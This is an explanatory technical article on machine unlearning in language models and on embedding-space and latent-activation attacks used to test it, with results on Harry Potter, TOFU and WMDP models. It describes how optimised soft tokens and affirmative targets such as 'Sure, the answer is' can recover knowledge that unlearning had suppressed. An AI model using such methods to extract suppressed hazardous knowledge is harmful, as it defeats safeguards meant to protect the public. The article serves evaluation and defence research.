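# Embedding-space attacks as tests of machine unlearning

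## What is a language model supposed to lose when it unlearns?

Machine unlearning means editing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Developers want this for several reasons. European data-protection law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, publishers object when a model reproduces their books, and a model with detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens remains a hazard even if it has been trained to refuse. Checking the edit is difficult because a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still contain it. Embedding-space attacks are one family of checks, in which a researcher feeds the model vectors that no typed prompt would produce, tunes them by optimisation, and sees whether correct answers return. How to interpret a returned answer depends on what the edit was supposed to remove,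 and papers differ on that.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up an embedding for each token, a vector that usually has thousands of entries, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The intermediate vectors, called hidden activations, exist only while the model processes a particular text. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, so whatever the model has learned from its training text must be stored in them.

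Unlearning starts from two collections of text, a forget set whose influence the developer wants to remove and a retain set whose influence should stay. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives enhanced pandemic pathogens as an example of forget-set material and general biology as an example of what to retain.

### Three standards of success

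The retraining standard compares the edited model with one that never had the data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, want the edited model to behave like a model trained on the retain set alone. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, write this as an optimisation problem. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of the retrained model, and let $D$ be some measure of distance between distributions. Unlearning then means finding

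$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ contains the output distributions that the chosen method can reach. For a large model $p^*$ is rarely available, since retraining is the very cost that everyone hopes to avoid. The formula also concerns outputs only and does not mention weights. Nor does it demand complete ignorance: a model retrained without the Harry Potter novels would still have read reviews and encyclopaedia entries, and would presumably still connect Harry with Hogwarts.

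The inaccessibility standard, as Łucki and colleagues state it, requires that the knowledge be out of reach by any means short of full retraining. Their working criterion for safety is that unlearning has failed if at least one method recovers significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or after further training on data that share little or no information with the target knowledge. The restriction on the data prevents anyone from teaching the model the missing facts again and calling it a recovery. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of inaccessibility, but failed attacks can't prove it because a better attack may exist.

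The ordinary-prompt standard is the weakest and the easiest to measure. An evaluator asks the edited model questions about the forget set in plain text and counts the correct answers. This may be enough for some purposes. Ren and colleagues suggest that legal compliance may require strong guarantees that the data are gone, while a developer filtering harmful knowledge may only need to control the output. Controlling the output seems sufficient for a company that keeps its weights private, but much less so for one that publishes them.

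The terms "removal" and "suppression" describe the state of the model itself. Knowledge is removed if the weights no longer encode it, and suppressed if they still encode it but it does not reach the output under ordinary prompts. A model with suppressed knowledge meets the ordinary-prompt standard by definition. It may also meet the retraining standard on the prompts in a benchmark, since that test compares only outputs. It fails the inaccessibility standard once someone finds a way to extract the knowledge, as attacks on several unlearned models have done. Removal does not guarantee a match with a retrained model, because an edit can destroy much else along with the target knowledge.

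In their survey, Ren and colleagues classify existing methods by whether the designers intended removal or suppression, not by what the methods achieve. They place gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation under removal, and RMU under suppression. They also discuss findings that many methods designed for removal may behave like suppression in practice.

### How the main methods work

Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct text. *Gradient ascent* runs this backwards on the forget set. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, and $\mathcal{D}_F$ for the forget set. The method minimises

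$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

This quantity has no lower bound, and the gradient does not shrink once the answer has become improbable. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon starts producing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. *Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set $\mathcal{D}_R$ to counteract this. It minimises $-L(\mathcal{D}_F) + L(\mathcal{D}_R)$, where $L$ is the average training loss.

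*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) repairs the missing lower bound. It compares the current model with the model before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. The gradient for each example equals that of gradient ascent times a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. At the start the two models are identical and the weight is 1. As the answer becomes much less likely than it was originally, the weight approaches 0 and the pressure stops. For a simple logistic-regression model Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and NPO only in proportion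 to its logarithm. In practice researchers often add a retain-set term here too.

*RMU*, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the hidden activations. Its designers pick one layer, draw a random direction $u$ once, and train the weights so that forget-set text produces activations close to a multiple of $u$, while retain-set text produces the activations it always did. Averaged over tokens, the loss is

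$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_F}\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_R}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h_\theta$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the same activation in the original model, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The later layers then receive something they cannot use. Łucki and colleagues describe the effect as persistent noise that sets in once the model has detected hazardous context. A network that scrambles hazardous text selectively must still be able to recognise it, although recognising a topic takes far less than knowing the answers.

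None of these losses has a term for what the weights encode. Gradient ascent and NPO penalise the probability of particular answers, and RMU penalises the distance between activations at one layer. Optimisation will make whatever change to the weights lowers the loss most readily, and masking an answer may often take a smaller change than erasing it.

### The models and benchmarks that researchers attack

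The earliest of the three test beds is a version of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, which Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, edited to forget J. K. Rowling's novels. They rejected plain gradient ascent because it can damage the model's general grasp of language without removing its knowledge of the books. For example, if the text reads "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is'" and the next word is "Harry", penalizing the model for predicting that word would damage its grasp of the phrase "my name is". They instead tried to work out what a model that had never read the books would have predicted for every token in them, and to train on those predictions.

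They estimated these generic predictions in two ways and combined them. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, which gave a *reinforced* model with even stronger Harry Potter habits, and marked down every token whose score had risen:

$$g = b - \alpha\,\max(0,\; r - b).$$

Here $b$ and $r$ are the scores that the baseline and the reinforced model give to every possible next token, and $g$ is the resulting generic score. The constant $\alpha$ was 5, and the maximum is taken separately for each token, so a token's baseline score changes only if reinforcement raised it. GPT-4 also compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with neutral replacements such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The baseline scores came from running the model on the text with these replacements. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels, with the original text as input, took about one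 GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training.

Eldan and Russinovich tested the edited model with 300 prompts designed to reveal familiarity with the books. A familiarity score based on its completions fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on general benchmarks dropped only slightly (from 0.440 to 0.414 on one set of science questions, for instance). The model still leaked a few details, such as "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult for people of non-magical parentage. They warned that their prompts could miss more adversarial ways of extracting information, and they released the model so that others could try.

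This model is a realistic test because it learned about Harry Potter in ordinary pretraining, from text spread over many web pages. But for the same reason, nobody has a matching Llama-2-7B trained without text about Harry Potter, so there is no direct way to measure how many questions such a model would answer correctly under the same attack.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* benchmark to close that gap. They prompted GPT-4 to invent about 200 authors, each with assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations, and to write 20 questions and answers about each one. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then makes it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the base model cannot know them, and fine-tuning is the only source of the knowledge to be removed. Fine-tuning a second model on the retain set alone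 also takes little compute. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) treats that retain-only model as an approximation of ideal unlearning.

ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the reference answer reappears, in order, in the model's answer. On TOFU, Llama-2-7B scored 0.985 after fine-tuning and 0.364 before, when it could not have known any of the authors. Much of that 0.364 is probably shared phrasing. For example, one reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that gave the same sentence with "Romance" at the end would match eight of the ten words but get the only fact wrong. A ROUGE-L score can therefore support a claim that an attack has recovered TOFU knowledge only if it exceeds 0.364.

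Maini and colleagues therefore based their main test on a different quantity. For a question $q$, take a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers in the same style. The truth ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}} P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where the exponents correct for the length of each answer. A low value means that the model still favours the truth. The researchers compute the ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain-only model, and apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. They call the p-value forget quality. A value above 0.05 counts as success, because the test cannot then tell the two models apart. None of their four baseline methods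 got there on the smallest forget set. Zhang and colleagues later reported that NPO with a retain-set term passed on the largest, 20 authors, while keeping most of the model's general ability.

Although its authors are invented, the TOFU benchmark is not perfectly clean. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) cautions that information may leak through the GPT-4-generated text and keep an unlearned model from matching the retain-only one exactly. Maini and colleagues' first draft of the benchmark gives this concern some basis, since most of its authors were born between 1970 and 1980 and its book titles repeatedly used "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". They then assigned the attributes in advance to break up these patterns, but a model can still guess some details of a formulaic biography it has never read. Knowledge from five passes over short question-and-answer pairs may also be stored differently in the weights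 from knowledge built up over pretraining, so a result on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge of hazardous biology.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) concerns hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, its creators wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous information and removed sensitive material, so a low score is direct evidence only about this related knowledge. Łucki and colleagues used 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a model cannot lower its score simply by refusing.

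Zephyr-7B, the open-weight model in most of these experiments, scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after RMU. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. WMDP tests knowledge that the model learned in pretraining and that people have serious reasons to remove. But it has no retrained reference model, and random guessing would get about a quarter of the answers right.

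### A low score with every weight in place

A drop from 64.4% to 29.9% need not mean that the model has lost most of the knowledge. GUARD-IT, the method Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) present in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, produces the same kind of drop without changing the model's weights.

It has an offline part and an online part. Offline, the researchers sort the forget-set documents into clusters by topic, run them through the model, and store the average activation of each cluster at one fairly early layer. They store one average for the retain set as well. Online, a small separate encoder compares each incoming question with the clusters. If no cluster is similar enough, the model runs as usual. If one or more are, the system averages their stored activations, takes out the component that points the same way as the retain-set average,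 and rescales the remainder to a vector $\hat v$. It then changes the hidden activation $h$ at that layer to

$$h' = \left(h - \alpha \hat v\right)\cdot\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha \hat v\rVert}.$$

The subtraction turns the activation away from the forbidden topic, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how far. The fraction restores the activation's original length so that later layers still receive vectors of a normal size.

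With this in place, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, within a point and a half of guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU's figures are 28.20% and 57.50%, which Turani and colleagues took from the original publication and did not measure again. So on this benchmark, a method that removes nothing looks slightly better than one that retrains the weights. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the content stays in the parameters and that deleting the stored vectors brings back the original model.

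A score near 25% does not establish removal, because the model scores near 25% on cybersecurity under GUARD-IT with every weight intact. Cybersecurity is arguably the easier target, since the model had only about 18 points to lose, and Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology because this small gap makes the cybersecurity results volatile. That is a good reason to distrust a fine ranking of GUARD-IT against RMU, but it does not justify inferring removal from the score.

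The more demanding test on TOFU has the same problem. On the smallest forget set, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, GUARD-IT reached a forget quality (a p-value) of 0.77, far above the 0.05 threshold. By TOFU's own criterion, the system was indistinguishable from a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, although the underlying model had been through the full fine-tuning. The smallest set has just 40 questions, and a test on so few will miss many real differences. On the set of 10 authors, GUARD-IT clearly failed, with a p-value of 0.0014. A damaged model can also pass, because the test compares truth ratios and doesn't check whether the output makes sense. Turani and colleagues report a weight-editing method that passed with 0.58 on a three-billion-parameter model whose answers had largely degenerated.

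Researchers disagree about whether to call such a system unlearning. Łucki and colleagues exclude a comparable method, which filters prompts before they reach the model, because it leaves the weights and any hazardous knowledge in them unchanged. Ren and colleagues count methods that never change the parameters as unlearning. If unlearning means editing the model, GUARD-IT does not qualify, and under any definition it is suppression. The label matters less than the fact that a user who types questions and reads answers cannot be sure which kind of system they are using. Finding out requires access to the model by some means other than ordinary prompts.

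## How does an embedding-space attack question an unlearned model?

A language model turns text into vectors, called embeddings, before processing it. A tester with a copy of the weights can skip the text and feed in vectors directly, including ones that match no word. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) uses this to test unlearning. The tester places a few extra vectors after a question, adjusts them until the model is likely to begin an answer, and then lets the model finish the answer unaided.

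### The procedure, with an invented author

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on facts about an invented novelist, Teodor Alvenmark, and then makes the model forget him. One of the facts is that he comes from Bergen. When asked "Which city does Teodor Alvenmark come from?", the unlearned model names another city or produces nonsense. Each of the model's embeddings has 4,096 numbers.

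The tester first freezes the model's weights so that the test can't add to what they store. Relearning, unlike this attack, changes the weights by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a little data. The tester then converts the question into embeddings through the usual lookup and keeps these fixed too. For a 12-token question, the embeddings contain 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 numbers.

The tester appends soft tokens to the question. These are vectors that have the same length as an embedding and that the optimiser can change. Schwinn and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 20 soft tokens. Five give the optimiser 20,480 numbers to adjust. The researchers generally set the starting values to the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks.

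The optimiser also needs a target. For TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the target was the phrase "Sure, the answer is", which mentions no author and no city. Write $e$ for the question's embeddings, $s$ for the soft tokens and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ for the tokens of the target. The cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(e\,\|\,s),\,y\big) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p\,(y_j \mid e, s, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

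is the negative log-probability that the model $F$ gives to the whole phrase, with $\|$ meaning that one sequence follows the other. Say the phrase has five tokens, and the model at first gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, each with the earlier ones already in place. The loss is then about 8.7, and the phrase as a whole has a probability of 0.016%.

Backpropagation, the calculation that developers use in ordinary training, gives the slope of this loss with respect to each of the 20,480 numbers. The tester changes the soft tokens accordingly:

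$$s^{t+1} = s^{t} - \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_{s}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(e\,\|\,s^{t}),\,y\big)\Big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so with the step size $\alpha$ at 0.001, every number moves by 0.001 at each step in the direction that would lower the loss. Schwinn and colleagues found this signed update more stable than plain gradient descent, a version scaled by the gradient's length and a version with momentum. The attack updates all the soft tokens at once, whereas earlier attacks that searched for real words changed their tokens one at a time.

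The unlearning experiments repeated the update 100 times. In the example, the five probabilities might climb to 0.9, 0.95, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.98, lowering the loss to 0.45 and raising the probability of the phrase to 64%. The tester then feeds in the question, the soft tokens and the target phrase, and the model writes the next 100 tokens. If they include "Bergen", the try counts as a success. The optimisation made no reference to Bergen, so its steps would have been the same if the correct answer had been Lisbon.

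One weakness of this design is that the tester supplies the opening phrase during generation. A model that has to continue "Sure, the answer is" can't easily change the subject, with or without optimised vectors before the phrase. *Soft Prompt Threats* does not include a baseline with the phrase but without the vectors, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

### Why the perturbation has no size limit

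Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit the size of the change so that the altered picture still looks the same to a person. An unlearning test doesn't need this limit because the change doesn't have to go unnoticed. Schwinn and colleagues wanted the worst output the model could produce, so they did not constrain the soft tokens, which can end up far from the embedding of any real word.

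With their settings, a hundred steps of 0.001 can move each number in a soft token by at most 0.1, and the whole token by at most $0.1\times\sqrt{4096} = 6.4$ in Euclidean length. On the Harry Potter questions, soft tokens that had moved further from their starting point were associated with less fluent text and fewer correct answers, and using more soft tokens also lowered the success rate. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The loss depends only on the opening phrase, so an optimiser with many free numbers can make that phrase likely in ways that spoil the text after it.

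### One question or many

So far the soft tokens have served a single question. In this individual attack the tester solves a separate problem for each question $i$, with its own embeddings $e_i$ and target $y_i$:

$$\min_{s_i}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_i\,\|\,s_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The universal attack looks for one set of soft tokens that works across $N$ questions:

$$\min_{s}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(e_i\,\|\,s),\,y_i\big).$$

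A universal attack differs from an individual one only in averaging the loss over many questions. Each of the 20,480 numbers moves in the direction that lowers the average loss, so the attack will not keep a change that helps with the question about Alvenmark's birthplace but hurts with thirty others. Averaging therefore works against overfitting, and on the Harry Potter questions universal attacks did better than individual ones at every number of soft tokens tested.

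A universal attack also lets the tester optimise the soft tokens on some questions and apply them unchanged to others, which an individual attack does not. Schwinn and colleagues optimised on half of their questions and held out the other half, then repeated the test with a quarter for optimisation and three quarters held out. If soft tokens optimised without any question about Alvenmark still bring back "Bergen", the word cannot have come from the optimisation.

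### What the attacker optimises towards

The update rule works with any target, but the choice of target greatly affects how to interpret the result, because it determines whether the optimisation uses any correct information about the forget set.

A neutral target, such as "Sure, the answer is", does not reveal the answer. For the Harry Potter questions, Schwinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write a separate affirmative opening for each question, and they checked by hand that none contained the answer. A correct name after such an opening must therefore come from the weights or from a guess. A guess is a real possibility because the target pushes the model to answer whether or not its weights contain the answer. A model with no information about Alvenmark will probably still name a city after "Sure, the answer is". Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their target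 makes invented answers more common.

The tester can instead optimise the soft tokens towards the answer itself, here "Teodor Alvenmark comes from Bergen". The loss falls whenever "Bergen" becomes more likely, so the gradient depends on the correct answer at every step. A soft token has thousands of adjustable numbers, which is more than enough to encode the name of a city. If the model then prints "Bergen", the tester cannot tell from the output alone whether the soft tokens recovered a stored fact or forced the word.

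Answer targets have legitimate uses outside testing. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) optimise perturbations towards the forget-set text itself, then train the model to withstand them. For a defender who wants a strong attack to train against, it makes little difference whether the attack retrieves the text or injects it. Schwinn and colleagues also used real text as a target, in an experiment on a Llama-3-8B model that had not undergone unlearning. They took pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book and optimised one universal soft prompt on 527 pairs so that the first sentence would lead to the second. On 100 other pairs, the overlap with the true continuation doubled from 0.11 to 0.22. The soft prompt was not optimised on those pairs, so the most direct form of injection cannot explain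 the increase.

With multiple-choice questions, the target can be the correct letter on a set of training questions. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used 64 of WMDP's biology questions to optimise universal perturbations. Instead of appending soft tokens, they perturbed the embeddings of a fixed sentence that comes before every question in the test and introduces multiple-choice questions about biology. The only correct information used in the optimisation is one letter out of four for each training question. Che and colleagues argue that because their attacks have to work for any prompt, success reflects the model's own capability and not a forced answer. That seems right for answers to particular unseen questions, but a perturbation could still exploit a pattern in the benchmark, such as a tendency for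 the longest option to be correct.

A success with the neutral target is the easiest to interpret, but that target may be too weak. Making an answer likely to begin helps if the model still computes the answer but avoids giving it. RMU, however, scrambles the activations that later layers would use to compute an answer. Soft tokens could make "Sure, the answer is" highly probable in such a model and leave the scrambling in place, because nothing in the loss depends on undoing it. With the correct letters as the target, the loss does depend on undoing it, but the attack then receives some information about the answers.

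### Reading the intermediate layers

Knowledge could also remain in the network's intermediate layers and disappear only near the end. Schwinn and colleagues looked for this with what they call a multi-layer attack. It uses the logit lens, an older technique that converts the hidden activation at an intermediate layer into a next-token prediction, as though the activation had come from the last layer.

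Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so each generation step yields 32 candidate tokens, one per layer. The system records all of them but adds only the last layer's token to the running text. The tester counts a success if any of the 32 resulting sequences contains the answer. In the example, the last layer might produce "Lisbon" while layer 28 produces "Bergen" at the same position. Answers of several tokens are presumably harder to catch this way, because once the last layer has produced the beginning of "Lisbon", every layer predicts what follows that beginning, and layer 28 cannot complete a different long name.

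This variant optimises the soft tokens in the same way but reads answers from all of the model's layers instead of only the last. In an earlier version of their paper, Schwinn and colleagues report that this raised the success rate of a universal attack with one soft token from 25.5% to 30.9% on the 55 Harry Potter questions, a difference of three questions. The last layer produced the most correct answers and the first 16 layers produced none, so there is little sign here that the middle layers expose much knowledge that the last layer does not.

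### Perturbing hidden activations

A latent attack changes the activations inside the network. Sheshadri and colleagues split the model into two parts. The first, $f$, turns the text $x$ into hidden activations at a chosen layer, and the second, $g$, turns those activations into output probabilities. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ in between and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon,$$

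where $\tilde y$ is the output the attacker wants. For unlearning, $\tilde y$ is the forget-set text, and the loss is the usual negative log-probability of each token given the ones before it.

The attack optimises $\delta$ by projected gradient descent, which shrinks $\delta$ back to length $\epsilon$ whenever a gradient step makes it longer than that. It adds $\delta$ to the residual stream, the running sum of vectors to which each layer contributes. When the data consist of prompts and completions, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt positions. They found that perturbing several layers, each with its own limit, usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. For RMU, however, perturbing the activations just before the layer that RMU targets worked best.

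If the tester perturbs the 12 question tokens about Alvenmark at four layers, the optimiser has 12 × 4,096 × 4 = 196,608 numbers to adjust, nearly ten times as many as in five soft tokens. These changes also apply directly to the model's intermediate results, while a soft token can affect the answer only through the network's computation on it. If the attacker could alter an activation without limit, it could become unrelated to the text that produced it, so the cap $\epsilon$ keeps it within some distance of what the model computed.

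There is no principled value for that distance. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits by trying a range of values. They also point out that a single Euclidean limit is arguably unnatural because activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a shift of a given length may be normal in one direction and far outside the normal range in another. In an appendix, they rescale the space to account for this variation.

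Sheshadri and colleagues developed these perturbations for training. The attacker finds a $\delta$, the developer updates the weights so that the model behaves well with $\delta$ in place, and the two steps repeat. Che and colleagues used the same kind of perturbation as a test. They froze the unlearned model, optimised one universal perturbation with a cap on its length, and applied it at layer 5 to the sentence that introduces the multiple-choice questions. In the models they treated with RMU, the method edited layers 5 to 7, so the attack acts at the first edited layer.

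### How many tries a score includes

Schwinn and colleagues score their Harry Potter experiments by cumulative success. For each of $n$ questions the tester collects a set of responses $R_i$, and the question counts as answered if the correct answer $a_i$ turns up in at least one of them:

$$\text{CU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i,\qquad \delta_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ appears in } R_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

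(Here $\delta_i$ only marks success and is unrelated to the perturbation above.) The tester gets the responses from a single optimisation by having the model answer with the current soft tokens after different updates. The main text of *Soft Prompt Threats* gives 20 tries per question, but according to an appendix, the researchers evaluated the output after each of the 100 updates in the unlearning experiments. A multi-layer attack multiplies the number of responses by the number of layers, so 100 updates and 32 layers give 3,200 sequences in which the answer to one question might appear.

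They count this way because they think a model should never reveal sensitive information, however often somebody asks. They appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on obscurity. That seems a sensible standard for a home address or a password.

Cumulative success is a much less reliable measure of what a model knows, because it rises with the number of tries even if nothing else changes. Suppose the unlearned model has lost all trace of Alvenmark and picks at random among 50 plausible cities. It has a 2% chance of naming Bergen in one try. Its chance of naming Bergen at least once is $1-0.98^{20}$, or 33%, in twenty independent tries, and 87% in a hundred. The real inflation is smaller because successive stages of one optimisation are far from independent. The soft tokens barely move between stages, so the answers will often repeat.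 The inflation also depends on the question, since a model is more likely to guess a literary genre by luck than an unusual surname.

In the earlier version of the paper, Schwinn and colleagues ran the unlearned Harry Potter model without any attack, drawing random samples from its ten most likely tokens at each position. An average try succeeded 3.6% of the time, but over 100 tries the model answered 27.8% of the questions correctly at least once. If every question had had the same 3.6% chance on every independent try, the cumulative figure would have been about 97%. The successes must therefore have clustered on a minority of questions, which the model got right on roughly one try in eight. Some of these successes may well reflect knowledge that survived the unlearning. Even so, an attack's cumulative score should be compared with the unattacked model's score over the same number of tries,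 because the single-try accuracy of 3.6% is far too low a baseline. The best embedding attack, at 30.9%, was barely ahead of random sampling on this comparison. The gap per try was wider, since embedding attacks that had triggered the target phrase succeeded 9.7% of the time, so a cumulative score can also hide a real difference between two methods.

The tester also has an advantage over a real attacker, because the tester knows the correct answer and can pick out the one response in a hundred that says "Bergen". An attacker who does not know the answer might see a hundred responses, with "Lisbon" in thirty of them and "Bergen" in four, and have no obvious way to choose.

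On TOFU, where answers are full sentences, Schwinn and colleagues used ROUGE-1, which counts the individual words that a response shares with the reference answer, regardless of order. Shared phrasing inflates both ROUGE-1 and the related ROUGE-L score. Long responses can raise ROUGE-1 further if it measures recall, because 100 tokens have more chances to include the reference words than a short reply. The researchers describe their cumulative version as the *minimum* score over all responses to a question, but a worst-case measure of leakage would take the maximum, so this may be a mistake. If they took the maximum, the scores are inflated in the same way as cumulative success, whereas taking the minimum would understate what the attack brought out.

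Multiple-choice accuracy avoids most of these problems because the model gets one attempt per question and blind guessing scores 25% on average. Combining this format with cumulative scoring would make no sense, since a blind guesser with 20 tries would find the correct letter for more than 99% of the questions. A milder form of the problem remains when researchers run many attacks on a model and report the best result, as Che and colleagues do in their summary of 11 attacks. A letter also reveals less than a sentence, because picking the correct option from four is easier than producing the answer without any options.

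### Who can run the test

The tester needs the model's weights, software that accepts embeddings in place of text, and enough memory to run backpropagation through the whole network. For a latent attack, the tester must also be able to change the activations while the model is running. A chat window or a text-only programming interface provides none of this. The tester also cannot translate a finished soft prompt into words and type it in. The attack stopped working when Schwinn and colleagues replaced each optimised vector with the nearest real token.

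The kind of target determines what else the tester has to know. With a neutral target, the tester needs the answers only for scoring, so someone who wanted to recover the forgotten knowledge could run the same attack without them. An answer target is useless to that person because they would already need to have the answer. Correct letters fall in between, because anyone can optimise on a benchmark's published questions and then ask about something else.

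These requirements hardly restrict anyone when a model is open-weight, because everyone who downloads it has the necessary access and the developer can't withdraw the weights afterwards. The attacks are also fast. In experiments on bypassing safety training, Schwinn and colleagues measured an average of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds for an embedding attack, compared with more than 1,300 seconds for GCG, a well-known method that searches for an effective string of real tokens. An embedding-space attack on an open-weight model therefore tests it under realistic conditions. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include attacks on weights or activations.

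A developer that keeps its weights private can run these tests internally, and an outside auditor can run them if the developer grants access. One reason to do so is that the weights may leak. Che and colleagues give a more general reason, by analogy with structural engineering. Engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load because nobody can foresee every load. Evaluators similarly cannot try every prompt, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Text prompts could therefore produce worse behaviour than testers have found with them, and a stronger kind of attack may reveal behaviour that undiscovered prompts could also produce.

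The evidence is mixed on whether a model's vulnerability to embedding-space attacks predicts its vulnerability to text attacks. Across 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Che and colleagues found that models more vulnerable to embedding and latent attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. They then tried a proprietary text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team couldn't access. The correlations were weaker for this attack, and only two other kinds of tampering, pruning some of the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text, still clearly predicted vulnerability to it. If people can reach a model only through text, a successful embedding-space attack is a reason to search harder for a prompt that does the same, but it doesn't show whether such a prompt exists.

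## What did the attacks recover from models made to forget fiction?

Schwinn and colleagues attacked two kinds of model that were supposed to have forgotten fiction. The first was Eldan and Russinovich's edited Llama-2-7B, which had learned about Harry Potter in pretraining. The second was a Llama-2-7B chat model that Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned on TOFU's invented authors and then made to forget two of them. Scores on both rose sharply under attack. The Harry Potter answers are good evidence that some knowledge had stayed in the weights, although the attack recovered hardly more of it than repeated sampling did. The TOFU scores are much harder to interpret because they measure word overlap, not factual accuracy.

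### Fifty-five questions about Harry Potter

GPT-4 wrote the 55 questions, each with a short answer that a keyword search could find. The published examples, which cover Hermione's last name, Harry's two best friends, and the sport he plays at Hogwarts, are easy. The table converts the reported percentages to counts. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, which treat the questions as a random sample of possible Harry Potter questions.

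| Model and test | Answers checked per question | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 19 of 55 (34.5%) | 23–48% |
| Unlearned model | 1 | 2 of 55 (3.6%) | 1–12% |
| Unlearned, random sampling | 100 | 15 of 54 (27.8%) | 18–41% |
| Unlearned, best universal attack, last layer only | up to 100 | 14 of 55 (25.5%) | 16–38% |
| Unlearned, best universal attack, all layers | up to 3,200 | 17 of 55 (30.9%) | 20–44% |
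| Unlearned, attack and sampling together | not stated | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 27–51% |
| Unlearned, best attack on held-out questions, all layers | up to 3,200 | 12 of 42 (28.6%) | 17–44% |

(The sampling figure of 27.8% fits 15 of 54 questions but not any whole number out of 55, so either one question dropped out or the figure contains a slip. The numbers of answers follow the paper's appendix.)

The rise from 2 correct answers to 17 is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions. But the attack's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 44%, and this range leaves out two other sources of error. The table shows the best of several versions of the attack that Schwinn and colleagues tried, and the attack had many more chances at each question than the unattacked model did.

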